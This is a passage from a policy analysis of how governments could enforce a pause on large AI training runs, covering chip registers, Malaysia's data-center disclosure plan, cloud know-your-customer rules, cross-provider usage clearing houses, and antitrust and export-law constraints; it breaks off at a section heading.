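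A government could instead set the size limit in chips, or in aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' computing power. Either is closer to what a pause restricts than a limit in megawatts, which also covers data centers that only store files and allows more computing power as chips become more efficient. But the government has to rely on the owner for a chip count, whereas it can read a power meter itself. It could use both measures by requiring every site above the power limit to register. A site with no AI chips would then have to do little more than declare that it has none.

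### What to record, how often, and who keeps the list

The entry for each site should list the model, quantity and serial numbers of its chips. It should also name both the building's owner and the owners of the machines, because these are often different companies. In colocation, a landlord leases space, power and cooling to tenants who install their own computers, so listing only the landlord would not identify who controls the chips.

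Electricity readings offer a rough check on the declaration. A site with 5,000 declared H100s should draw about 7 megawatts at full load, so if the meter shows 15, an inspector can ask what else is running. But the readings can't replace the declaration. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) quotes the technology website Tom's Hardware as saying it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of AI chips at a site from power use alone.

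The power an operator declares in advance is an even poorer guide to its number of chips. w.media's *Data centers in Malaysia consume 50% of declared demand* (2025) reports that Malaysian data centers were using 603 megawatts in June 2025, 47 percent of the 1,276 they had declared. The country's energy commission suspected speculative applications. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the difference would power about 480,000 H100s, so a regulator who estimated chip numbers from declared demand could overcount by several large clusters.

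Sales records are a better check. If a manufacturer has sold a company 20,000 chips and that company's entries add up to 12,000, the inspector knows that 8,000 are missing. This works for chips that a company has moved or failed to declare, but chips that a government is hiding are much harder to find.

How often owners should update their entries depends on how quickly they can move chips or complete a run. An annual update takes little work, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 32,600 H100s takes only 90 days and could begin and end between two updates. Owners could also move chips between updates. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, says some companies rented space in local data centers, imported chips and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA. A register for a pause would therefore work better if it required owners to give notice within days whenever a large number of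 chips arrives, leaves or changes hands, with a full count once or twice a year to catch anything the notices missed.

The host country is the obvious choice to keep the register, because its officials can enter the building, read the meter and check imports at customs, though it may be reluctant to find anything that would scare off investors. A country that controls chip exports can demand the manufacturer's sales records, but it needs permission to inspect a site abroad. An international body could combine the host's records with the manufacturer's, and rival governments might trust it more than they trust each other, but they would first have to agree to create it.

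Egan and Heim propose an organization similar to the Financial Action Task Force for controls on computing power. The task force sets common standards against money laundering and publishes a list of countries that fail to apply them, while each member writes its own laws. Egan and Heim have customer checks in mind, but the same arrangement would suit registers of data centers, with each country keeping its own in a common format. That would probably be quicker to set up than a single world register, though it would leave each government in charge of its own figures.

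### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia plans to collect some of this information by law. On November 12, 2026, Johari said that companies planning data centers there would have to disclose who operates them, where they are, how much electricity they use, and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual AI chips) they bring into the country, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The law is meant to enforce export controls. Malaysia has restricted the movement of advanced American AI chips since 2025, under pressure from Washington, and wants to know that imported chips stay in the country.

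The minister has since narrowed the plan, so operators will have to declare only GPUs that are subject to American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). That makes sense for export control but would leave a large gap in a pause, because a developer could train a model above the limit on Chinese chips that never appeared in the register. Import counts also differ from the number of chips on site, because some chips are re-exported. Johari has not said whether operators must declare GPU models and serial numbers or whether officials will inspect the sites, according to The Vanguard USA.

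Under the plan, operators will have to pay for electricity capacity that they reserve but don't use, so a company that books 100 megawatts and draws 50 will pay for all 100. This gives operators a reason to declare what they expect to need, which would make the power figures more useful.

Identifying customers will take longer. In late November, the ministry had no details from operators about their Chinese customers, although an American rule had required data centers since November 19 to obtain a license to supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. An analyst at MBSB Research, quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), found this understandable. Malaysia had never required operators to disclose their customers, most operators had signed confidentiality agreements, and a colocation landlord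 may not know who ultimately uses the machines. The analyst recommended a secure channel for operators to report to the authorities without exposing commercial secrets.

The government expects to introduce a data center bill in parliament in 2027. At the time of the announcement, 55 of 117 approved projects were already operating, so the law would have to cover existing sites as well as applicants.

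### The Egan and Heim scheme

American banks have to identify their customers and the people who own or control corporate customers, and report suspicious transactions. Egan and Heim propose similar know-your-customer (KYC) checks for computing power. Their scheme covers any customer, American or foreign, whose total use exceeds a threshold measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). They suggest initially setting the threshold at about the amount that developers had used to train leading models such as GPT-4. Only a handful of customers would have reached that threshold in 2023.

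The provider can apply the threshold using its billing records. Customers who want this much computing usually negotiate with a sales team, so the provider can often complete the check before it signs the contract. If a customer's use builds up gradually, the provider receives a warning at 50 percent of the threshold and another at 80 percent. At 100 percent, the provider cuts off any customer that has not passed the check.

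The customer must supply its registered name and address, proof of incorporation, tax number, and a list of its directors and senior managers. It must also identify its beneficial owners, meaning the people who exercise substantial control over the company or hold at least 25 percent of it. For each of them, the provider records a name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identification number. The provider checks the answers against government registries, asks in general terms what the computing is for, and, where relevant, looks into anyone the customer sublets it to.

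Providers would also report customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government. The profile might include companies on the Entity List, companies whose funding is unclear, and companies that ask for far more computing power than the leading models have needed. Reports of such large requests would be especially useful under a pause, because they would warn the authorities before a training run begins.

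Under a pause, providers would have to check customers well before their computing use reaches the limit, because a customer identified only at the limit may already have completed the forbidden run. Reaching the limit wouldn't prove a violation, though, because a customer's total use can include testing and revision as well as the final training run. Egan and Heim note that, for this reason, developing a model may take two to four times as much computing as the final run.

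Customers can also stay below the threshold on purpose. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, people began splitting them into smaller ones, and Congress made this a crime. A developer that used 40 percent of the threshold at each of three providers would reach 120 percent in total without triggering a warning. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information to catch this, but antitrust law may restrict such sharing.

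The ownership check catches a developer that rents through several companies with the same owner. It works less well when the developer spreads ownership among several people. If five people each hold 20 percent of a company, none of them counts as a beneficial owner without also exercising substantial control, which a provider would find hard to establish from the documents alone.

Providers, too, may ignore their duties. Regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Egan and Heim conclude that regulators need to impose serious penalties for deliberate violations, and they suggest rewarding employees who report them. A pause might last only a year or two, so its regulators would have to start enforcing the rules much sooner than bank regulators did.

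### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The United States has come closest to imposing such checks on all its cloud providers with *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed that January by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. The rule mainly targeted foreign hackers who rent American servers, and a second part dealt with foreign customers who train large AI models.

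The rule covered American companies that rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software ("infrastructure as a service"). American resellers had the same duties, and providers had to make their foreign resellers carry out checks. Foreign subsidiaries of American providers were exempt. That exemption would matter greatly in a pause, because an American provider could serve the same customer through a subsidiary abroad.

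Providers would have had to collect every customer's name, address, email, phone number, source of payment and internet addresses, and the same information about its beneficial owners, again using a 25 percent ownership test. They would have had to verify the identity only of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. The bureau would have let each provider choose its own method, as long as it led to a reasonable belief about who the customer was. Providers would also have needed a procedure for refusing, monitoring or closing the accounts of customers they couldn't verify.

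Providers also had to report when a foreign customer used their services to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. The bureau intended to set the technical conditions later, and these might include an amount of compute. Foreign resellers had to submit the same reports to the American provider, which would forward them to the department.

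A provider couldn't escape the duty by not asking questions, because the rule counted deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge. That definition would be worth copying in a pause. But the reports didn't have to include American developers, so they would have left out most of the world's largest training runs.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), an industry group whose members include cloud providers, web hosts and domain registrars, objected that the definition was so vague that it could cover blogging platforms and online storage. A provider would in effect have to check all its customers to find out which were foreign. The department had estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, but the coalition cited a survey of banks in which a review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. The coalition also expected customers to leave for foreign providers,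 and quoted a presidential advisory committee's conclusion that such checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers.

Most of these objections are much weaker against a rule that covers only large rentals of AI chips. Renting 758 H100s for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour costs about $3.3 million, so a $4,500 check would add little more than 0.1 percent. Someone who needs thousands of connected chips also has far fewer providers to switch to than a hacker who needs one server and can find another provider in minutes. But a 210-day review would still delay legitimate customers for longer than many training runs last, and customers could still move to countries without checks.

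The 2024 rule seems never to have taken effect. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as proposed. By then the executive order behind the training reports was no longer in force, though the identity checks had a separate basis in an order that Trump signed in January 2021. A draft bill dated January 11, 2026, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would direct the Commerce Department to make providers verify their foreign customers, which would probably be unnecessary if the 2024 rule were in force.

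### Shenzhen University's intermediary

Reuters reviewed more than 50 procurement tenders in public Chinese databases and found out how Chinese institutions were reaching restricted chips (Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024, *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals*). At least 11 institutions had sought restricted American technology or cloud services, and four of them named Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, as the provider. Those four went through Chinese intermediaries rather than dealing with AWS directly.

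Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an AWS account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, which the United States had banned from export to China. An intermediary called Yunda Technology supplied the account. The purchase broke no American rule because the rules covered the export of chips, not remote access to them. AWS said it complied with all applicable laws. The law did not require anyone to find out who was behind the intermediary.

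The purchase was also far too small to matter for a pause. Even at a low price of $2 per chip-hour, $28,000 buys 14,000 hours on an H100, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP at 40 percent utilization, which is one five-hundredth of 10²⁵. A KYC scheme should set its threshold high enough to exclude such a customer.

A more worrying tender in the same review came from an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China, which wanted to rent 500 servers with eight A100 chips each. Those 4,000 chips amount to about 20 million TPP and could perform almost 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. A company in Hefei won the tender as an intermediary, but the documents didn't name the cloud provider that owned the chips, and the reporters couldn't identify it.

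Both cases became known because the institutions had published their tenders. A private company that bought computing power the same way would have left no public record.

### What officials have established about Megaspeed

Megaspeed operates on a much larger scale. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, according to a Bloomberg review of trade records cited in NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be around 115,000 chips, more than three times as many as a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs.

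Megaspeed faces two separate allegations. American authorities began investigating the company in 2024 because they suspected it had passed restricted chips on to buyers in China, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In November 2026, the New York Times reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, was running Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor owned by the Malaysian company YTL, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). In that account, the chips stayed in Malaysia and Alibaba used them remotely.

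No court or agency has publicly found that either allegation is true. The Commerce Department said it added the companies to the Entity List because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department doesn't say a diversion took place. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but has not charged the company, according to NextShark.

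The companies deny wrongdoing. Megaspeed says it takes export controls seriously and has hired an American law firm to review its chip inventory. Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary Apex is also on the list, calls the listing "erroneous" and says Apex never diverted restricted chips. YTL calls the report about its data center speculative and says it provides colocation to multiple customers, according to *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist*.

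Different records would help settle the two allegations. Investigators need to compare sales with the machines on site to test whether chips went to China. In May 2025, they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped supplying the company a month later, and American and Singaporean officials carried out an inspection. A register with serial numbers would have let investigators start that comparison much earlier, but it wouldn't show whether Alibaba was using chips that had never moved. Someone would have to ask Speedmatrix whose work it was running and check the answer to find that out.

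Malaysia had neither kind of record, so its government had to start by establishing where Speedmatrix's chips were. On November 12, Johari said he had no plans to investigate the company because he saw no law that would apply if it had bought chips for use in its own data centers. After the American listing, his ministry was working with customs to find out whether the chips had left the country, and it said it would advise data centers not to host or serve the listed companies.

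### Following one rental through three companies

Ordinary know-your-customer (KYC) checks can all succeed without identifying the user. In a hypothetical case, Alder owns 4,000 H100 chips in Malaysia and rents them for 90 days to Birch, a reseller in Singapore. Birch rents them to Cedar, a software company in Thailand, and Cedar gives a developer access. At 40 percent utilization, the chips perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP over the 90 days, which would exceed a pause limit of 10²⁵ FLOP.

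| Company | What it knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | Chips, hours, power use and network traffic; Birch's name and owners | That Cedar and the developer exist |
| Birch | Cedar's name, owners and payments | Readings from the machines; whom Cedar serves |
| Cedar | The developer's name and payments; who logs in | Readings from the machines |

Alder asks Birch who owns it, and Birch asks Cedar the same question. Birch and Cedar both answer truthfully, and all the documents are genuine. Neither check identifies the developer, because the developer owns no part of Birch or Cedar.

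Asking "Who will decide what these chips compute?" would reveal the developer. Birch would have to ask Cedar, and Cedar would have to name the developer or lie. If Cedar claims that the work is its own, an investigator can ask where the money comes from. The rental costs about $17 million at $2 per chip-hour, and a small software company would have trouble explaining how it could pay that much itself. Investigators can also check the internet addresses from which people log in.

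The rule proposed in 2024 might not have led anyone to identify the developer. If Alder were an American company, Birch would count as its foreign reseller and would have to verify Cedar. But the rule defined a foreign reseller as someone with an account at an American provider. Cedar's account is with Birch, so under that definition Cedar would have had no duty to identify the developer. If Alder were the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company, the rule wouldn't have covered the rental at all.

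A pause could close this gap by extending the duty to identify customers to every company that resells access to the chips. Each contract would require the buyer to name the next user before handing over access, and Alder would have to switch off any capacity whose final user had not been named. A buyer could still give a false name and go undetected until someone checked it, but a prosecutor could then use the buyer's signed statement.

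Birch has a commercial reason to resist, because once Alder knows that Cedar wants 4,000 chips, it can offer them to Cedar directly and leave Birch out. Birch and Cedar could instead send the names and the chips' serial numbers to the authority that keeps the register. The authority could then match the developer to the machines, and Alder would learn only whether it may keep them running.

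## Combining the records of competing providers

To catch a developer that splits its computing among several providers, someone has to add up the providers' records for each customer. The addition is easy, but the providers are competitors, they may list the same customer under different names, and two of them may report the same chips.

No cloud providers are known to pool usage records for this purpose. The closest working precedent is information sharing between American banks. Most of the legal analysis covers agreements between AI developers rather than between cloud providers.

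### The smallest useful record

Several providers could send their records to a clearing house, which would add them up by customer. It could do this with seven items of information about each rental.

| Item | What the clearing house needs it for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identifier | Finding the same customer at other providers | Company X's registration number |
| Corporate parent | Grouping affiliated companies | X Holdings |
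| Chip type | Looking up the peak speed | H100 |
| Chip-hours | Calculating the amount of computing | 2.1 million |
| Dates | Adding up the right period and projecting ahead | March 1 to May 29 |
| Location | Spotting duplicate reports, contacting the host country | Register number of the site |
| Resold or not | Avoiding double counting | Not resold |

The clearing house should convert chip-hours into FLOP itself. If one provider assumed 30 percent utilization and another assumed 40 percent, they would report figures a third apart for identical rentals. At 40 percent, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the rental in the table comes to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

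Each record should give the hours the customer has used so far and the end date it has booked. The clearing house can then project, weeks in advance, the total that the customer will reach.

The record leaves out prices, code, training data and the names of the customer's staff. A clearing house doesn't need these details to calculate a total, and competitors could profit from seeing the prices. Providers already hold everything in the record except, in some cases, the parent company and the resale status. According to Heim and colleagues, they already exchange customer information with other companies to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk.

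### Counting resold chips once

Suppose a pause sets a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. Provider A sells 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reseller B, which rents all of it to customer X. Provider C sells X another 3 × 10²⁴, and provider D sells 2 × 10²⁴ to Y, an affiliate of X. A, B, C and D all report truthfully.

| Reported by | Customer | FLOP | Resold? | Counts toward X's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 4 × 10²⁴ | Yes | 0 |
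| B | X | 4 × 10²⁴ | No | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| C | X | 3 × 10²⁴ | No | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| D | Y | 2 × 10²⁴ | No | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | | 9 × 10²⁴ |

A clearing house that traced A's chips to X and added every record along the way would get a total of 1.3 × 10²⁵, 30 percent above the limit. The authority might then stop a company that was actually 10 percent below the limit. The clearing house can avoid this error by counting computing only where someone uses it. It would then ignore A's record, because A has marked the capacity as resold.

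This rule gives resellers an easy way to hide computing. If B reported nothing, the clearing house would ignore A's record and have no other, so it would miss 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The clearing house therefore has to check that the computing a reseller buys equals the total it resells, uses itself and leaves idle. If B bought 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and reported only 3 × 10²⁴ for X, the missing 10²⁴ should count as B's own use until B explains it. If a reseller stayed outside the scheme, everything it bought would count as its own use, which would give it a reason to join.

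### Recognizing the same customer

Suppose that Y rents 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP from D instead of 2 × 10²⁴. The group's real total is then 1.1 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the limit. If D leaves the parent company blank, or gives a name that the clearing house doesn't connect with X, the records show 7 × 10²⁴ for X and 4 × 10²⁴ for Y, which appears to be an unrelated company. Both totals are comfortably below the limit, so nobody investigates.

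Names are a poor way to match customers across providers' records. Companies change them, banks and registries abbreviate them, and a Chinese name can have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. A registration number is better, although a subsidiary has a different number from its parent. Financial regulators already use a 20-character Legal Entity Identifier for companies that trade derivatives, and each company is supposed to list its direct and ultimate parents in the code's public entry. A clearing house could require the same code from every large customer. The system counts a company as a parent only if it includes the subsidiary in its consolidated accounts, so the entries don't show minority owners or link a customer to a contractor that rents chips on its behalf but doesn't belong to it. Providers would have to find such contractors through know-your-customer (KYC) checks that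 extend to the final user.

Matching can also group companies that should be counted separately. If the clearing house grouped all companies that share a 25 percent owner, an investment fund with stakes in two rival developers would turn them into a single customer. Common control is a better test than common investors. Even a correct total may cover several training runs, so when a total exceeds the limit, the clearing house should ask the customer what it is doing and have the answer checked before any stop order is issued.

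### Where to do the sum

Providers could report to their own governments, report to a common clearing house, or ask each other about customers as the need arises.

| | Each provider reports to its government | All report to a clearing house | Providers query each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Good within a country; misses use abroad | Best, if all large providers take part | Only customers that somebody asks about |
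| Confidentiality | Rivals see nothing; the government sees its providers' large customers | Rivals see nothing; the operator sees everything | Rivals learn who shares their customers |
| Speed | Fast at home, slow across borders | Fast, if reports are frequent | Fast for one question, slow for a full total |
| Damage from a breach | One country's records | Everyone's records | One provider's records and the answers it received |

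National reporting would be the easiest to set up. American banks send reports of large cash transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. FinCEN received 21.5 million such reports in fiscal 2025. A government may also give many agencies access to its database. 464 American agencies can search FinCEN's database, and total searches that year exceeded 63.9 million. A register of who trains which AI models would contain far fewer entries, but an AI developer might reasonably worry about access on that scale.

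National reporting fails when the customer rents in several countries. If B reports to Singapore, C to the United States and D to Malaysia, the three governments see 4 × 10²⁴, 3 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and none sees the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵. They could exchange records on request, as financial intelligence offices do. FinCEN, the US office, received 1,131 requests from foreign counterparts in fiscal 2025 and sent 539 of its own. But a government has to suspect X before it can request X's records, and in this case none has grounds to.

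Queries between providers have the same weakness. If the 50 percent warning in Egan and Heim's proposed scheme triggered the queries, nobody would ask about X, which stays at or below 40 percent of the limit everywhere. A trigger of 10 percent would work much better, because a developer would need at least eleven providers to exceed the limit without triggering a query. But it would also trigger queries about every customer that rents about 325 H100s for 90 days. With 20 providers in the scheme, each such customer's name would go to its provider's 19 competitors, and any of them could make the customer an offer.

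A clearing house can combine providers' records without showing them to competitors, because it sends each provider only instructions about its own customers. It would also be the most attractive target for a spy, since its records would show which developers were preparing a large model and where the chips were. The operator could reduce the damage from a breach by storing site numbers and customer codes separately from the lists that identify them, and by deleting records too old to belong to a current run, though it would still have to keep records for longer than any run might last.

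How often providers report matters as much as where the reports go. If X's group uses 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a steady rate over 90 days, it passes the limit on day 82. With monthly reports due 15 days after each month ends, the clearing house would learn on day 75 that the group had used 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by day 60. The next report would arrive on day 105, two weeks after the run had finished. Weekly reports would help, but having providers report the end dates of bookings would help more, because once the group had signed all its contracts, the clearing house could project that its total would exceed the limit.

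A combination looks most practical, in which providers would report rentals above a tenth of the limit to their own governments, and governments would forward those records to a joint clearing house. Small customers would never appear in the clearing house's records, and each government could check its own providers' figures before passing them on. This still depends on governments being willing to forward the records.

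### How American banks share information

Banks face a similar problem, since a money launderer with accounts at five banks may look harmless to each of them. Congress addressed it in 2001 with section 314 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which has a mandatory part and a voluntary one.

Under 314(a), the mandatory part, FinCEN sends the names of suspects to financial institutions, which must search their records. According to the Treasury Department's inspector general, FinCEN has told them since 2012 to reply only if they find a match, and then to name a contact person. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects. The program reached 13,887 institutions and produced 64,259 positive responses, or about nine per subject. A pause authority could use the same method to find all the providers that a developer uses, if it already suspects that developer.

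The voluntary part, 314(b), lets financial institutions share information about people or companies they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism. Under the regulation, eCFR's *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*, a bank must file a notice with FinCEN every year and check that the other institution has filed one too before sharing anything. The institutions may use the information only to identify and report such activity, to decide whether to keep an account or carry out a transaction, or to meet their other duties under the same rules. They must also keep it secure. If they meet these conditions, they get a "safe harbor", meaning that customers can't hold them liable for the sharing.

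Many financial institutions have participated, but only to a limited extent. The table compares figures from FinCEN's *314(b) Participation and Reporting*, which covers calendar 2020, with FinCEN's figures for fiscal 2025.

| | 2020 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered institutions | Over 7,000 | Over 7,200 |
| Institutions that cited 314(b) in a suspicious activity report | 1,523 | Over 1,690 |
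| Reports that cited it | 17,384 | Over 65,480 |

The number of reports citing the program almost quadrupled in about five years, which suggests that its users find it worthwhile. But fewer than a quarter of registered institutions cited it in a report in fiscal 2025, and those reports made up about 1.4 percent of the 4.8 million that FinCEN received. Actual use is higher, because the count leaves out sharing that cleared a customer of suspicion. Voluntary registration also covers only about half as many institutions as the mandatory inquiries do.

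Legal uncertainty is one reason for the low use. Mondaq's *FinCEN Clarifies The Scope Of Section 314(b) Information Sharing Includes Fraud* reports that institutions hesitated to share information about fraud because they weren't sure the safe harbor covered it. In June 2026, almost 25 years after the law passed, FinCEN confirmed that a suspicion of fraud is enough for the safe harbor to apply. It also confirmed that banks may share personal details, in any format and in real time, even if the recipient has no connection with the customer. Pape (2026), in *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, reports that the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, welcomed this but wants Congress to write the protection into law. Guidance is easier to withdraw than a statute is to repeal, and FinCEN rescinded its previous fact sheet the day it issued the new one.

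The Treasury has also complained that banks share too little data about fraud, according to American Banker's *Treasury accuses banks of 'insufficient data sharing' on fraud*. The American Bankers Association described plans for an exchange that would let banks share this data almost immediately, and hoped to open it eventually to every institution that 314(b) covers. This would move banks from individual queries toward something like a clearing house.

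The protection also largely ends at the American border. Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026) explains that a bank may pass information to a foreign affiliate for the permitted purposes, but the safe harbor applies only if the recipient is subject to the American rules. If a pause copied this rule directly, the exchanges it most depends on, such as those between C in the United States and D in Malaysia, would have no legal cover.

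A bank also needs a suspicion before it can use 314(b), but X's suppliers in the example have none. This is the strongest reason for a pause to require routine reports above a fixed amount and to keep 314(b)-style questions for following up doubtful cases.

### Adding up figures that nobody sees

Cryptographic methods can calculate a total without showing anyone the separate figures. One method splits each figure into random parts and sends each part to a different server. In units of 10²⁴ FLOP, the three records that count toward X's group in the original example could look like this:

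| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | −9 | 3 | 4 |
| C | −5 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 7 | 1 | −6 | 2 |
| Sum | 12 | −2 | −1 | 9 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes only the sum. The three sums give the correct total of 9, but no server can find out what any provider reported unless all three collude. Real systems draw the parts from a range so large that one part reveals nothing. In more elaborate versions, the servers can compare the total with the limit and reveal only whether the total is higher.

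The providers also have to find out that they share a customer. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, which lets two parties learn which entries their lists share and nothing else. In one version, each provider scrambles its customer codes with a secret key and sends them to the other, which scrambles them again with its own key. The order of scrambling does not affect the result, so a customer on both lists ends up with the same doubly scrambled code. Scrambling with a publicly known formula would not be enough, because there are so few large AI developers that anyone could scramble all their names and look for matches.

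The basic methods are mature. Danish farmers used this kind of computation in 2008 to set prices in a sugar beet auction without revealing their bids, and in 2019 Google released software that finds matching entries in two lists and adds up the values attached to them. Processing a few thousand rental records would be a small task by comparison. But there is no known trial with cloud providers' usage records, let alone one with providers in rival countries.

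Cryptography would not help with the errors in X's case. Private set intersection finds identical codes, so it would miss Y unless D had entered the right parent company. Cryptographic methods also would not detect a false figure, and the error would be harder to catch because no inspector could look at the figure. A government that can lawfully demand its own providers' records has little need for these methods. They would be more useful between governments that are willing to learn a total but won't hand over their customer lists.

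### A pact between rivals and a legal duty

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. They treat some agreements as illegal "per se", without considering the justification. These usually include agreements between competitors to limit output.

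Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause agreed between developers looks very much like a limit on output. A developer that pauses alone, or under public pressure, has made no agreement and runs little legal risk, but a lone pause achieves little. A pact becomes more credible when its members commit formally, notify each other, check compliance and punish defectors, but those terms would also help a plaintiff prove an unlawful agreement.

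Felstead also considers having each developer contract separately with an auditor, which would test models and trigger the pauses. He finds this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

Good intentions may not be a defense to an antitrust claim. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would endanger the public. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. A developer's lawyers would still have to warn of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who aren't bound by a federal promise not to sue.

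Cloud providers can pool records without agreeing to sell less, but sharing information carries its own antitrust risk. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has argued that sharing information can violate Section 1 even without an agreement on prices, and even if the companies receive only aggregated data. These are arguments from court filings, not rulings. American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges* describes one of the underlying disputes, in which the department objected to landlords sharing current rents and occupancy rates through common software. Chip-hours by site are close to an occupancy rate for data centers, and a provider that knew its rivals were full could raise its prices. Adding up the figures before returning them to providers would therefore not be a complete defense, and it would be safer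 to return nothing.

If providers jointly decided to cut off a customer, they would be doing more than sharing information, and a court could treat their decision as a group boycott. Each provider should therefore act on an order from the authority rather than on an understanding with its competitors.

The existing antitrust exceptions don't fit a pause well. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures, and members that notify the government in time risk only actual damages instead of triple damages. Holland & Knight, a law firm, describes the protection for agreements to slow AI as "only partial". The act is meant for companies that do research together. It generally doesn't protect an agreement that, like a pause, restricts what each member researches separately. The firm expects a court to treat companies more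 favorably if they invest jointly in safety research while each decides its own timetable.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies to meet a threat to national defense, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defense against antitrust claims. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic so that competing suppliers could coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. The act exists largely to secure supplies, so an agreement to share usage records might fit it more easily than an agreement to train less, though either would need the president's support.

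Official guidance on cooperation between competitors would be a smaller step. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such guidance in 2026, and several respondents asked for it to allow cooperation on AI safety. The International Center for Law & Economics quotes Anthropic as saying that more clarity would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". An earlier joint statement by the two agencies, which Egan and Heim cite, is a useful model for cloud providers. In it, the agencies concluded that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

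A statute would remove most of the difficulty. If Congress required developers to stop above a stated limit, Felstead writes, obeying the law would plainly not be a conspiracy. The same reasoning should apply to a law that required providers to send seven items to a clearing house. This protection would cover only what the law requires, so the ordinary rules would still apply if two providers went on to discuss a customer's plans or prices.

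### European competition and data-protection law

Article 101 of the European Union's main treaty bans cartels and specifically names agreements that limit or control "production, markets, technical development, or investment". A pact between developers to pause training could limit at least two of those. The treaty exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and competition survives. Developers would have to argue that a pause counts as such progress, and no one has tested that argument. European law also treats a voluntary pact differently from a legal duty, because companies don't breach Article 101 if the law leaves them no choice.

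Data-protection law is a smaller obstacle for the seven-item record than for the KYC checks behind it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people and generally not companies, so it doesn't cover X's registration number and chip-hours. The names, birth dates and home addresses of X's owners are personal data, as are many internet addresses. Providers can keep those details and send the clearing house only the company's code, unless an investigation requires more.

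If providers do have to share the details, it matters whose law requires it. The GDPR lets a company process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but the obligation has to come from the law of the Union or a member state. A foreign authority's demand normally needs an international agreement behind it to be enforceable. A provider in Frankfurt could therefore give a clearing house X's chip-hours fairly freely, but an American order could oblige it to identify the people who own X only if a European law or a treaty supported the order.

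## Reaching data centers abroad through United States export law

American export law already binds data centers in other countries without a treaty. Most of the leading AI chips outside China are American designs, and the law still applies to them after they are sold, so an operator in Malaysia may need a US license before it puts its own chips to a new use. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied this principle to renting out computing power. The new rule is the closest existing model for enforcing a pause on cloud providers abroad, although it is meant to keep computing power away from Chinese companies.

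### How the law follows a chip

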